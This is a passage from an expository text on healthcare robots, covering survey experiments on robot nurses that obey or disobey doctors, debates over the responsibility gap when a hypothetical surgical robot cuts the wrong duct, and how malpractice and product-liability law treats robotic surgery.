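Laakasuo and colleagues then tested whether something else in the story could explain the gap.

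| What the experiment varied | Participants analyzed | How much lower the robot scored when it used force | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues praise the nurse's work or doubt its abilities | 981, online | 0.58 if competent, 0.68 if incompetent | Competent nurses scored higher overall |
| The next day, the patient is unchanged or has died of a sudden illness | 267, at a Helsinki library | 0.56 if the patient lived, 0.70 if the patient died | Scores were lower after a death, although the story did not link it to the nurse's decision |
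| The supervising doctor is a human or an AI | 500, online | Clearly lower, with no sign that the supervisor mattered | Disobedience scored higher when the order came from an AI, and highest when the nurse was also a robot |

The gap remained after all three changes, so it probably reflects more than a belief that robots are incompetent or a reaction to the outcome. Competence did affect one comparison. People preferred an incompetent human nurse to obey the doctor, even though this meant using force, but had no such preference for an incompetent robot. They also judged an incompetent robot that disobeyed more leniently than an incompetent human who did, so they did not always judge the two equally for respecting the refusal.

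Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people prefer robots that can disobey orders in favor of moral principles such as patient autonomy, but they acknowledge other explanations, including a general preference for humane treatment. In these stories, the nurse either disobeyed the doctor and respected the patient's refusal, or obeyed and used force. People may therefore dislike robots that overpower patients without particularly wanting robots that defy doctors. An experiment in which the doctor orders the nurse to leave the patient alone would help separate these explanations.

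The wording may also have influenced the results. In the English version, the human nurse "decides" what to do while the robot "calculates" that it is better, which makes the robot sound colder. The wording can't be the whole explanation, because the robot also "calculates" when it respects the refusal, and people did not rate it lower for that. A more serious limit is that the patient did not strictly need the drug, so the scores are weak evidence of how people would judge these decisions if refusing could lead to a stroke.

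### A robot that only insists

A reminder robot in a woman's home could not force her to take a tablet. *Ethics 4.0* (Soares, Piçarra and colleagues, 2023) used a story much closer to her situation. A patient at home, with no cognitive problems, refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. A nurse or a robot, called Lena in both cases, explains either the benefits of taking it or the harm of not taking it. Lena then either respects the patient's decision or tells her she will have to take the medicine. The researchers assigned each of 524 people, mostly Brazilian or Portuguese, to one of the eight resulting versions.

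| Rating from 1 to 7 | Human nurse and robot | Respecting the refusal and insisting |
|---|---|---|
| Moral acceptance | No significant difference | 5.16 for respecting, 4.54 for insisting |
| Moral responsibility | 4.44 for the human, 3.30 for the robot | No significant difference |
| Warmth | 4.28 for the human, 3.98 for the robot | 4.88 for respecting, 3.39 for insisting |
| Competence | No significant difference | 4.83 for respecting, 5.14 for insisting |
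| Trustworthiness | No significant difference | 5.11 for respecting, 5.37 for insisting |

As in the first Finnish experiment, people thought it more acceptable to respect the refusal, but they did not judge the robot more harshly than the human for overriding it. The robot that insisted scored 4.54 on acceptance. That is also the average for the robot and the human nurse together, so the human who insisted must have scored about the same. A gap as large as the Finnish one would probably have shown up in a sample of this size.

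The most likely explanation for the conflict is that Lena used words and the Finnish robot used force. A patient can ignore a robot that tells her to take a tablet, but she may be unable to stop one that holds her down. Laakasuo and colleagues cite earlier work by Vanderelst and Willems, in which people's judgments of a care robot depended partly on whether it repeated a request or gave the medicine by force.

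However, the two stories differ in other ways that could matter. The Finnish patient was in compulsory treatment, whereas Lena's patient was free to refuse. Soares and colleagues also told participants that Lena followed instructions programmed through an AI system, even when she was a human nurse, which may have made the nurse seem more like the robot. Their acceptance scale had more items and included whether Lena was nice. Researchers could settle this by using one story and changing only whether the robot insists or uses force.

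The responsibility ratings fit the Finnish interviews better. People held the human nurse more responsible than the robot whichever decision she made, but the robot's rating of 3.30 out of 7 is well above the minimum. One of the statements they rated was that Lena was responsible for the decision. Someone could partly agree with that because the robot caused what happened, or because giving medicine was its job, without thinking it deserved blame.

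People rated the agent that insisted as colder but slightly more competent and trustworthy than the one that respected the refusal. The difference in trust appeared only when Lena had talked about the benefits of the medicine; in that case, insisting scored 5.54 and respecting the refusal scored 5.01. The trust ratings should worry anyone who designs robots to score well on trust, because a robot adjusted to maximize them might override its patients, which the same participants considered less acceptable.

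### Whether a machine should decide at all

In these experiments, the robot had already made its decision. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, asked whether machines should make such decisions at all. In the first of their nine studies, people in the United States and Canada rated how permissible it was for a human driver or a computer program to make life-and-death decisions on the road. On a scale from 1 to 5, the human driver scored 4.33 and the program 2.80. People were also averse to machines making moral decisions in law, medicine and the military, and in medicine this held even when the decision had a good outcome. They were averse partly because they thought machines could not fully think or feel.

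*Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (2023) argues that people object only to certain decisions by machines, not to machi­nes deciding in general, since they accept a robot nurse that disobeys an order to override a patient. This contradicts Bigman and Gray less directly than it seems to, because people may approve of a robot's decision and still think the robot should not have been left to make it, as a patient might when a student nurse decides about her medicine.

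Bigman and Gray tried three ways to reduce people's aversion to machines making moral decisions. The aversion decreased when the machine only advised a human who made the final decision. Presenting the machine as more expert also helped, but only when the researchers made its advantage very obvious. Presenting it as more capable of feeling did not help.

That last result is surprising if people distrust machines partly because machines don't feel anything. Nääs, Thellman and Ziemke (2025) suggest a possible explanation in *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots*. They asked 271 people, mostly young adults in Sweden, how much of each of twelve mental capacities they would want in one of six kinds of robot, including a surgical robot. On a scale from 0 to 100, capacities such as planning and reasoning averaged between 68.9 and 75.6 for every robot except a cleaning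 robot. Capacities such as feeling pain or happiness averaged between 24.9 and 28.6 for every robot except a companion robot, which averaged 41.6.

Many participants wanted a robot to have no feelings, though a few added that it should still understand theirs. One wanted a surgical robot to understand how pain affects different patients without feeling any itself. Others doubted that a robot could know which morality was right, or thought that something nobody can hold accountable should not make moral decisions. People may therefore distrust a robot's moral decisions because it has no feelings, yet still not want a robot that has them. If so, making robots seem more emotional won't solve the problem.

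Interviews and discussion groups suggest that people prefer the advisory role that Bigman and Gray tested. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews about software that could help decide who receives a donated kidney. Most participants wanted a human to make the final decision, although some liked that AI might be more objective. In *Understanding Public Judgements on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2025), Australian discussion groups valued the information AI could provide but did not want it to have the main say over a patient's health. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), caregivers similarly distinguished robots that help with bodily tasks from those that mediate clinical judgment. But opinions vary, and the subtitle of *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?* (2024) describes autonomous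 technology as "a compelling alternative to humans".

### Decisions about life support

The research group behind the Finnish experiments later used much larger samples to study the difference in how people judge humans and machines. *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 5,837 participants in total. People approved less of a decision to withdraw life support when an AI doctor made it than when a human doctor did. This supports the idea that people hold machines to a stricter standard in some medical decisions, but it does not exactly repeat the nursing experiments, because the decision is different and more is at stake.

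The gap depended on how automated the decision was and on the patient's part in it. The beliefs that an AI was incompetent and that it could not explain itself well each accounted for some of the gap. A person can believe that a robot performs its tasks precisely and still doubt its competence to decide whether a patient should live, so the finding about incompetence is compatible with the earlier experiment, in which the gap remained despite praise for the robot's work. The finding about explanation resembles the care-home residents' preference for a nurse they could question.

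The University of Turku's *People accept euthanasia decisions made by AIs less* reports that the researchers ran these experiments in Finland, Czechia and Great Britain, again using stories. Michael Laakasuo, who led the project, said it is still "a scientific mystery" which decisions and situations produce the gap. A clinic therefore can't be sure whether patients will judge its reminder robot more harshly than a nurse.

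### Imagined robots and real patients

None of these experiments showed participants a working robot, and their judgments seem to have depended partly on the robot they imagined. After participants read about a robot, Soares and colleagues showed them six pictures and asked which was closest to the one they had pictured. About half chose one of the two most humanlike. People who imagined a more humanlike robot also tended to rate it as somewhat more competent and its behavior as somewhat more acceptable.

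The participants also differed from the patients most likely to use such robots. Only 11.5 percent of those in *Ethics 4.0* had ever needed healthcare assistance, although 43.9 percent had provided it at home. The Finnish care-home residents were much closer to the likely users, but they took part in interviews, not the experiments. A patient who has lived with a reminder robot for a year may trust it more than someone who has only read about it, or may be tired of it. Researchers could find out by following patients at home and recording when they ignore the robot, argue with it or ask for a nurse.

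Even that research would not show whether the robot was a moral agent. A person who calls a robot's action inhumane may be criticizing the people who designed it, just as someone can call a hospital's visiting rules inhumane without thinking that rules are agents. Public opinion about minds can also be badly wrong. Bigman and Gray note that people have denied full moral status to members of other races because of supposed differences in mind. Even if everyone agreed that a robot was a moral agent, Himma could say that it lacked the necessary consciousness. Floridi could likewise reject a consensus that it was not one, on the grounds that people had asked too much of it.

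People's ratings of robots are more useful for the practical question Behdadi and Munthe prefer, which is what human practices should include robots. If patients become frightened when they can't question a robot about an order, a clinic has a good reason to let them reach a person who can explain it. The clinic can do this without deciding what the robot is. The clinic should be more careful about basing the robot's principles on public opinion, because a majority can approve of pressuring a patient who has every right to refuse.

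## Who is morally responsible when a healthcare robot causes harm

The residents in the Finnish care-home interviews insisted that a robot nurse was not responsible for forcing medicine on a patient, but many could not say who was. Some philosophers think that, with certain machines, nobody can fairly be blamed for the harm, even if somebody has to pay compensation.

### Control, knowledge and the responsibility gap

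People usually deserve blame for a harm only if they had some control over it and knew, or should have known, that it might happen. A nurse who injects the wrong drug has an excuse if the pharmacy mislabeled the vial and she had no way to tell, but not if the label was correct and she didn't read it.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, applied these two conditions to machines. The manual for an ordinary machine sets out how it will behave, so an operator who follows the manual knows what to expect and takes over control from the manufacturer. If someone burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody who lights a candle expects an explosion. Matthias's argument about learning machines then runs roughly as follows:

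1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it well enough.
2. A machine that learns while it is in use changes the rules it acts by, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can fully predict or control what it does.
3. Therefore, for some of its actions, neither of them is responsible.
4. Nobody else has more control than they do, so nobody is responsible.

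How much control the programmer loses depends on the technique. She can read and correct the rules in an older expert system. A neural network stores what it has learned as a mass of numerical weights, so she can only test it. A system that learns by trial and error on the job has to make some mistakes to improve, so its designer must allow them.

One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images where no senior pathologist is available. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this also made false alarms more common, which can cause healthy people expense and great distress. Matthias thinks nobody can justly blame the programmer for a false alarm if everyone knew the program's limits beforehand. Having a senior pathologist check each result isn't an option, because the program is meant for places without one. He also thinks society can't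 realistically give up machines like this, so it will have to deal with the gap in responsibility.

The argument applies to fewer healthcare robots than it might seem. Lee and colleagues found machine learning in very few surgical robots' FDA submissions, and a manufacturer can turn off a network's learning before selling it. Such a network may still be hard to understand, but it remains the version that the manufacturer tested.

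Matthias also concludes too quickly that people aren't responsible for what they can't predict. He says that a statistic about how often a machine works well doesn't rule out errors, and so can't settle who is responsible for one. But a hospital that knows a robot will injure about one patient in a thousand knows enough to be responsible for exposing its patients to that risk. It is harder to say whether the hospital is also to blame for a particular patient's injury. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents Matthias's gap as a matter of degree: people become less responsible as they lose direct control. That is easier to accept than the claim that nobody is responsible.

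### Sparrow's argument, and what it would take to punish a machine

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) reaches a similar conclusion about weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding them would take too many resources. He then asks who is to blame.

The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and if so, the army accepted that risk. More importantly, an autonomous machine can by definition make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow thinks blaming the programmers for these choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer knowingly took a risk by sending the aircraft, as an officer does when firing artillery that may land off target. But an artillery shell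 doesn't choose where to land, and the more the aircraft really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer for its choice.

Sparrow also considers whether the machine itself could be responsible. He holds that a being can be morally responsible only if people can at least imagine punishing or rewarding it. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up, give its sensors electric shocks or destroy it. He doubts that any of this would be punishment, because on the most plausible accounts punishment has to make the wrongdoer suffer, and the suffering has to matter morally. Suppose an army punished a robot aircraft for a bombing and later found that another aircraft had dropped the bomb. If the punishment had been real, the army would have to feel that it had seriously wronged the robot, but nobody feels that way about a machine that was merely switched off.

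Wiping a surgical robot's memory after a bad operation may well prevent the next injury, but it does nothing for a patient who wants someone to answer for the harm. If engineers built a robot that could suffer in the way punishment requires, the hospital would owe it much of what it owes its staff. Sparrow points out that an army would then lose its reason for sending robots to war instead of soldiers.

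Sparrow's condition is consistent with blaming the dead, whom nobody can punish, because we can easily imagine punishing them while they were alive. A better objection to the condition is that punishment may have purposes other than suffering. In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, Cogley argues that designers have good reason to make robots responsive to moral criticism, and that punishing such robots could then make sense. But if the robot feels nothing, punishing it is hard to distinguish from correcting its software in an unusual way. Hakli and Mäkelä would excuse even a much more capable robot, because other people installed its values.

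Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who choose what to do without fully understanding its moral significance. The children aren't fully responsible for their actions, and their commanders don't fully control them. He concludes that using autonomous weapons is wrong, because respect for an enemy requires that someone can be responsible for killing him.

This conclusion does not easily apply to medicine. Unlike a surrendering soldier, who has agreed to nothing, a patient can agree to an operation meant to help him. People also accept some medical harms that are nobody's fault, such as a first allergic reaction to a drug. But Sparrow says that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were, and patients' families can reasonably expect the same from a hospital.

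### A robot cuts the wrong duct

Suppose a surgeon is removing a man's gallbladder. A robot performs one step on its own, closing and cutting the cystic duct, a short tube that joins the gallbladder to the main bile duct. The robot's neural network finds the cystic duct in the camera image and outlines it on the surgeon's screen. Three seconds later the robot cuts, unless she presses a pedal. The man's gallbladder is badly inflamed, and the two ducts have stuck together. The robot outlines the main bile duct instead and cuts it. The man needs a second operation and is ill for months.

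The company trained the network on videos of 4,000 operations from six hospitals. In its tests the robot cut the wrong structure about once in 1,000 operations, slightly less often than surgeons did, but few of the test patients had severe inflammation. One line in the manual mentions that inflammation can reduce accuracy. The surgeon had used the robot three times before.

Real systems do less than this. Seifi, Sahrai and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in General Surgery*, describe software that assesses whether the surgeon can see the anatomy clearly enough to cut safely in the same operation. They regard today's surgical AI as decision support and list liability among the open questions.

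**The surgeon** chose to use the robot on this patient and could have stopped it, but she had no control over how the network distinguished the ducts. She could see the inflammation, which surgeons know makes the ducts hard to tell apart, though three seconds may have been too little time to notice that the outline was wrong. Haltaufderheide and colleagues report that writers on robotic surgery expect surgeons to know its particular problems and to be ready to take full control if the machine fails. By that standard, she should probably have done this step by hand. She is somewhat to blame for carrying on, but not for the network's mistake.

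Funer (2026), in *Verantwortungsvoller Einsatz von KI und Robotik in der Medizin*, a German article on using AI and robotics responsibly, makes much the same distinction. A doctor can't be responsible for the inner logic of a closed system, but she can be responsible for deciding to use it, provided others have put her in a position to decide competently.

**The hospital** decided who could use the robot and how much practice they needed first. Haltaufderheide and colleagues cite an analysis of 42 American training policies, which required an average of 3.24 operations before a surgeon could qualify to use a surgical robot. Surgeons typically need about 5 to 20 operations to become proficient, and completing the learning curve can take as many as 250. Those figures are for robots that surgeons steer, and steering a robot may not teach a surgeon to supervise one. The hospital could easily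 have known that three operations were too few. It owed the patient a supervisor who could recognize a bad outline and take over in time, so it deserves a substantial part of the blame.

The manufacturer had more control than anyone else. It decided how to test the network, how long the surgeon had to react, and whether the robot would stop when the anatomy was unclear. It could not have predicted this particular cut, but it could have known that a network tested mostly on mild cases might fail on severe ones. It owed surgeons either better tests or a clear instruction not to use the robot on badly inflamed gallbladders. Sparrow may be right that a company can pass on responsibility by admitting a limitation, but only if the warning tells the user enough to act on it, which one line in a manual does not.

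**The hospitals that supplied the training videos** chose which ones to send. Seifi and colleagues note that surgical videos tend to show common procedures and contain few examples of the brief phases of an operation, which can skew a model. If the six hospitals left out their most difficult operations but told the company, the company is responsible for its decision to go ahead. If they knew what the videos were for and said nothing about the omission, they share the blame. A technician who labeled a few hundred ducts correctly did nothing wrong, although her work was one of the causes of the injury.

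**The regulator** decided whether the company could sell the robot and on what conditions. It relied on the company's evidence and on later reports from hospitals, though Haltaufderheide and colleagues cite evidence that complications and malfunctions often go unreported. It owed patients a careful review and a prompt response to any pattern of injuries. But Funer notes that European device approval generally requires proof of technical safety and performance, but not usually randomized trials that show a benefit to patients. An official who correctly applied a weak standard may deserve no blame, in which case the criticism belongs to the people who set the standard.

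Several people and organizations in this case fell somewhat short, but nobody did anything outrageous, and no single failing seems as serious as the man's injury. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. It differs from Matthias's responsibility gap because several of those involved had some control and should have known better. The two may still feel the same to a patient looking for one culprit.

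### How one changed fact moves the blame

Suppose the network found the correct duct, but a hidden defect in a sensor put the blade four millimeters to one side. The surgeon's decision to carry on despite the inflammation no longer explains the injury, so she bears almost none of the blame. The manufacturer is to blame if a reasonable inspection would have found the fault, and the hospital is to blame if it skipped maintenance that would have found it. If no reasonable inspection would have found the fault, nobody deserves blame. Under Matthias's rule, the manufacturer is still responsible for the exploding candle, but in a case like this the rule makes more sense as a way of deciding who must remedy the harm than who is to blame.

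Suppose instead that the robot paused and displayed a warning that it might have misidentified the ducts, and the surgeon pressed "continue" because she was running late. She had control and the relevant knowledge, so most of the blame moves to her. But if the same warning appears in nine operations out of ten and is nearly always a false alarm, much of the blame moves back to the company, because its design has led surgeons to ignore the warning.

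The remaining change makes the robot's action unforeseeable. The company tested the robot thoroughly on inflamed gallbladders, and the surgeon had plenty of practice and no sign that anything was wrong. The robot kept learning after the hospital bought it. Over hundreds of successful operations, it picked up a pattern that failed for the first time on this man, and no reasonable test would have revealed the problem.

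This case is closest to Matthias's, but somebody still decided to let the robot keep learning. If a version that no longer learned would have been just as good, the company and the hospital took an unnecessary risk with their patients. If continued learning made operations safer overall, and the man had agreed to the remaining risk, it is hard to find anyone to blame.

Nobody looks for a culprit after an unforeseeable allergic reaction. A robot cutting the wrong duct feels different because the robot selected the duct, and people expect a surgeon to answer for that choice. Yet a careful surgeon can also cut the wrong duct when the anatomy is misleading, and her colleagues may conclude that she did nothing wrong. If the robot's mistake was of that kind, there was no blame for anyone to bear. A responsibility gap is most convincing when the robot makes a mistake that nobody could have foreseen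 and that would be inexcusable in a surgeon, such as cutting a duct that any trainee would have recognized. Neural networks sometimes fail in ways that no competent person would, so such cases are possible, though they are probably much rarer than talk of a "gap" suggests.

### Replies to the responsibility gap

Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He argues that responsibility covers several practices, and that people can nearly always use at least one of them. After the unforeseeable cut, the man can demand an explanation from the company and insist that it change the robot, and the company can accept that this is its job. But Matthias could agree with all of this, because he claimed only that nobody deserved *blame*, and a company can explain a mistake without being to blame for it. Tigard's reply works best if the man mainly wants an explanation and a safer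 robot, which may be true of many patients but surely not of all.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that Sparrow's position is incoherent because if a machine really makes decisions, it is responsible for them, and if it doesn't, its behavior comes from decisions that people made. Sparrow's comparison of such machines to child soldiers is a good answer to this. A six-year-old who opens the medicine cabinet has made a decision, but nobody thinks that she is fully responsible for it or that her parents made it for her. It is much less clear whether any current robot is enough like a child for the comparison to work.

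Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci agree that there is a problem but divide it into four gaps, only one of which is Matthias's. They also think these gaps have causes other than machine learning. The examples in the table come from the duct injury.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who fairly deserves blame | Nobody could have foreseen the cut |
| Moral accountability | Someone who understands what happened and can explain it to those affected | The surgeon can tell the man only that the robot outlined the wrong duct |
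| Public accountability | An explanation from a public body that citizens can examine | A public hospital signed a contract that keeps the robot's test results secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duties toward the system and are able and willing to carry them out | The engineers assume that surgeons will catch errors, and the surgeons assume that the engineers have removed them |

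Critics can object that only the culpability gap is a real gap. The hospital that agreed to keep the test results secret is responsible for doing so, and calling the result a "gap" may make a bad decision sound like a feature of the technology. Closing the other three gaps would also not solve Matthias's original problem. Both points seem right, but the division is still useful. Even a robot that never learns can create those three gaps, so they affect hospitals now, and hospitals can address them by keeping records and agreeing in advance who checks what. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose meaningful human control as the broader remedy.

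Another reply is that people can take responsibility for harm that was not their fault. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a truck driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel something a bystander doesn't, and people would think worse of him if he shrugged it off. A surgeon whose robot made an unforeseeable cut might visit the patient, apologize, and make sure the injury is repaired as well as possible. Some philosophers go further and suggest that someone could agree beforehand to answer for whatever an autonomous machine does.

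Agreeing to accept blame for harm a robot causes doesn't make a person blameworthy. A mother who offers to go to prison for her son's crime is still innocent. The people most likely to sign such an agreement may be those least able to refuse, such as a junior surgeon whose contract depends on signing. Such an agreement is more attractive if it commits people to duties, like explaining the injury and helping to repair it, and if they have the time and money to carry them out.

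John Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps may be welcome, because sometimes every available choice seriously wrongs somebody and whoever chooses has to live with it. Suppose two patients have equally strong claims to the last ventilator on a ward. Whichever patient the doctor chooses, the other may die, and the doctor may feel guilty for years although she did nothing wrong. If a machine made the choice, nobody would have to carry that burden.

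Somebody still decided to use the machine and chose the rules it follows, so handing over the choice may hide the responsibility without removing it. Hospital managers may also come to describe ordinary shortages as tragedies. There is some value in a doctor feeling the weight of the choice, because she may fight harder for another ventilator. Danaher's argument does not apply to the duct injury, because there was a right duct to cut and nobody had to wrong anyone.

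### Does the nearest person take the blame?

When nobody clearly deserves blame, people may still blame someone. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the passengers, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system she barely controlled, which protects the system and the people behind it.

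One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel made it appear closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators misjudged what was happening and made the accident worse. Much of the early criticism focused on their mistakes, although other people had designed the misleading panel.

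A surgeon who uses da Vinci is usually not in this position, because she controls every cut. The surgeon in the duct case is partly in it. She could have refused to use the robot, and surgeons have more say than almost anyone over how an operation proceeds. But once the robot started, she could control it only with a pedal and had three seconds to act. Sparrow describes a similar problem for fighter pilots, who decide when to fire but may rely on software to identify hostile aircraft. The pilot makes the final decision but has no real way to check the information behind it. Matthias also thinks that people can't supervise a machine that has better information than they do or works too fast for them.

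Whether the surgeon is a moral crumple zone therefore depends on how much blame she receives compared with how much control she had. In the original case, she deserves some criticism for not switching to manual surgery. If the hospital's report named "surgeon error" as the only cause, the hospital would be using her to protect the company and itself. The injustice would be greater if the company had worn down her attention with constant false warnings. Because she pressed "continue", her name would be in the log, and people could easily overlook the role of whoever designed the screen.

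Nurses are probably more exposed to blame than surgeons. Suppose that, in the earlier example of the woman who refuses her blood thinner at home, the reminder robot sends each refusal to a community nurse who receives alerts about 60 patients. The nurse opens the woman's alert five hours late, after the woman has had a stroke. A manager decided how many patients one nurse could watch, and the company decided how serious a refusal had to be to trigger an alert. The nurse decided neither, and unlike the surgeon, she could not have worked without the robot. But the woman's family will see from the records that the robot worked as intended and that the nurse was late.

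The person closest to a machine can still be to blame. If the nurse read the alert at once but left it for the next shift because she found the woman tiresome, she had both control and knowledge, and blaming her would be fair.

### Sharing responsibility without losing it

Recent medical writers often say that responsibility for such systems is shared. Funer gives the most detailed version. He starts from control and foreseeability, as Matthias does, but he sees control as spread across people, machines and institutions. He therefore proposes that everyone involved should have a definite part:

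- Developers answer for the quality of the data, the design of the model and checks for bias.
- Legislators, authorities and institutions answer for regulation, testing and risk management.
- Professional societies and clinics answer for evaluating and choosing systems and for offering training.
- Doctors answer for using a system thoughtfully and competently with each patient.

This view rests on the old principle that nobody has a duty to do more than she can. The principle works well in the duct case, where it makes the surgeon responsible for deciding to use the robot and the company responsible for the network's ability to recognize a duct. It also explains why the hospital was wrong to make the surgeon supervise after only three operations, since she didn't yet have the means to carry out that duty.

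Funer gives the robot no share of the responsibility. In *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, Miller (2025) argues that existing robots can't recognize moral properties such as rights and duties, let alone act for moral reasons. Miller concludes that they are not moral agents and bear neither individual nor collective moral responsibility. Floridi and Sullins would dispute part of this, but Floridi also holds that a mindless machine is not responsible.

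Miller's account of joint action also shows that people can be involved in the same injury in different ways. He says people act jointly when each does a part to reach a shared end, knowing that the others are doing theirs. A surgeon, an anesthetist and a scrub nurse fit this description, so it makes sense to say that they share responsibility for how an operation goes. The technician who labeled ducts two years earlier probably doesn't fit it, because she may not have known what robot her work was for. She has a separate and much smaller responsibility to label the ducts carefully.

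The main danger of sharing responsibility is that nobody will act on it. If five organizations each believe they have a fifth of the duty to test the robot on inflamed gallbladders, all five may leave the testing to the others. Funer recognizes this danger and says the purpose of dividing responsibility is to make clear whom to approach, not to dilute or conceal it. His list leaves some conflicts unresolved. The manufacturer decides how long the surgeon has to react, but the surgeon has to work within that limit, and it isn't obvious who should have noticed that three seconds was too short. Funer also admits that sharing responsibility may be hard to reconcile with the doctor's duty to oversee the whole treatment.

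A list of roles also doesn't show how to divide blame after an injury. Haltaufderheide and colleagues distinguish the duties people have before and during an operation from the responsibility they bear after something has gone wrong. They find that several writers want the duty to compensate to be distributed fairly, but that it remains unclear what would make a distribution fair. It is also unclear what would make a division of blame fair. In the original duct case, one reasonable person might mostly blame the manufacturer for its weak tests, and another might mostly blame the hospital for its weak training, without either being wrong about the facts.

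Hospitals can assign duties before that disagreement is settled. Before the first operation, a hospital could name the person with the authority to withdraw the robot, the person who reads near-miss reports, and the person who would explain to an injured patient what happened. If that explanation could say only that the robot had outlined the wrong duct, the hospital would need more information from the manufacturer before letting the robot operate.

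## How the law assigns liability for healthcare robots

Liability doesn't depend on moral blame, but a patient injured by a robot must still bring a claim that courts recognize, and what the patient must prove depends on whom they sue. In most countries, they can sue the clinician for negligence, the hospital for its own or an employee's negligence, and the manufacturer for selling a defective product. The details vary by country and, in the United States, by state.

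| Claim | What the patient usually has to prove | What a learning system makes harder to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's negligence | The clinician fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague, and this caused the injury | Whether a competent colleague would have noticed the system's mistake |
| Hospital's own negligence | The hospital chose, maintained or supervised the robot badly, or let untrained staff use it, and this caused the injury | Whether better checks would have caught a fault that developed after the purchase |
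| Hospital's vicarious liability | An employee was negligent while doing their job | The same as for the clinician |
| Manufacturer's product liability | The design, manufacture or warnings were defective, and the defect caused the injury | What the defect was, and whether it existed when the company sold the robot |

Vicarious liability means that an employer is liable for wrongs its staff commit at work, even if the employer was careful. This helps patients, because a hospital usually has more money than a nurse. The rule may not cover a surgeon who works at the hospital as an independent contractor, and the patient may then have to show that the hospital was careless in letting the surgeon use the robot.

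All of these claims require proof of causation. In the earlier example of the robot that cut a man's main bile duct, the manufacturer could argue that his inflamed anatomy would have misled a careful surgeon too. If the robot has kept learning since the operation, the version that injured him may no longer exist. According to Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* (2026), the parties may need to reconstruct which version was running, what data it received, what it displayed, its confidence level, and what the staff did in response. Without those records, the man may be unable to prove any of his claims.

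### Robots that a surgeon controls

Court cases about healthcare robots do not yet usually concern learning systems. The da Vinci Xi surgical robot contains no autonomous or self-learning AI, according to *Medical liability in paediatric robotic surgery* (Esposito, Gargiulo and colleagues, 2026). After an injury, the question is normally whether the fault lay with the surgeon, the machine or the hospital's arrangements.

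When a patient is injured during robotic surgery, it can be hard to tell whether the surgeon, the manufacturer or the hospital was at fault. In 205 operations on children, Esposito and colleagues recorded seven technical problems, none of which harmed a patient. The robot's arms lagged behind the joysticks in three operations, and a cutting or coagulation pedal malfunctioned in two. In the other two, someone accidentally disconnected a power cable and the robot shut down. If a blood vessel had torn during one of the delays, the surgeon could have blamed the lag, while the manufacturer could have blamed the surgeon's technique. An injury caused by a disconnected cable would suggest that the hospital was at fault. At the team's main hospital, adult surgical departments set up and maintained the robot that the children's surgeons used, so several groups within the hospital could have shared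 responsibility.

*Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* (Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2026) reviews 61 US malpractice cases from 2006 to 2021. Most claims concerned human error rather than a malfunction, and negligent surgery was the most common claim. Defendants won 77.8 percent of the verdicts in cases from 2014 on. Patients who received money got about $1.25 million on average.

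Two cases show how differently claims can end. A woman died of sepsis after a robotic hysterectomy in which staff missed a bowel leak, and the verdict assigned 40 percent of the negligence to the surgeon, 40 percent to a staffing agency and 20 percent to the hospital. In a gallbladder operation, a robot's arm moved spontaneously and tore the patient's liver. The claim alleged both a malfunction and improper use, but the parties settled for $700,000, so no court ruled on either allegation.

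### Why a device report does not prove a cause

Hsieh and Huang (2025), in *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery*, found 66,651 reports to the FDA of problems with da Vinci robots from January 2015 to June 2025. Surgeons performed an estimated 15.9 million operations with the robots in that period, which gives a rate of 420.1 reports per 100,000 operations, including 55.2 injuries, 3.1 deaths, 21.8 switches to another surgical method and 2.1 abandoned procedures.

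These rates imply roughly 490 reported deaths, but the robot did not necessarily cause them. *Reported Events Associated With Spine Robots* explains that a report describes an incident in which a device may have caused or contributed to harm, or malfunctioned in a way that could cause harm if it happened again. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must file reports, while clinicians and patients can choose to. A hospital might report a fatal bleed before anyone knows whether the robot or the surgeon caused it.

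The database also misses many incidents, according to *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters*, which used it to study heart catheters. The database doesn't record how many procedures took place, so researchers have to estimate the number from other sources. These gaps make it risky to compare robots. Hsieh and Huang found that the rate of reported injuries was 29.9 times as high for the da Vinci SP as for the X and Xi, but surgeons may use the SP for different operations, and hospitals may be quicker to report problems with a less familiar machine.

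*Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system* (Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani, 2025) pooled published clinical studies and estimated that malfunctions injured patients in 0.01 percent of operations, or about 10 per 100,000. The FDA reports include 55.2 injuries per 100,000. The difference suggests that many of the reported injuries had causes other than malfunctions, although the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different data.

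Reports can still help a patient in court. Twenty reports of arms moving unexpectedly would make it harder for the manufacturer to claim that nobody could have known of the danger, though they wouldn't prove that this happened in the patient's own operation.

### Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical

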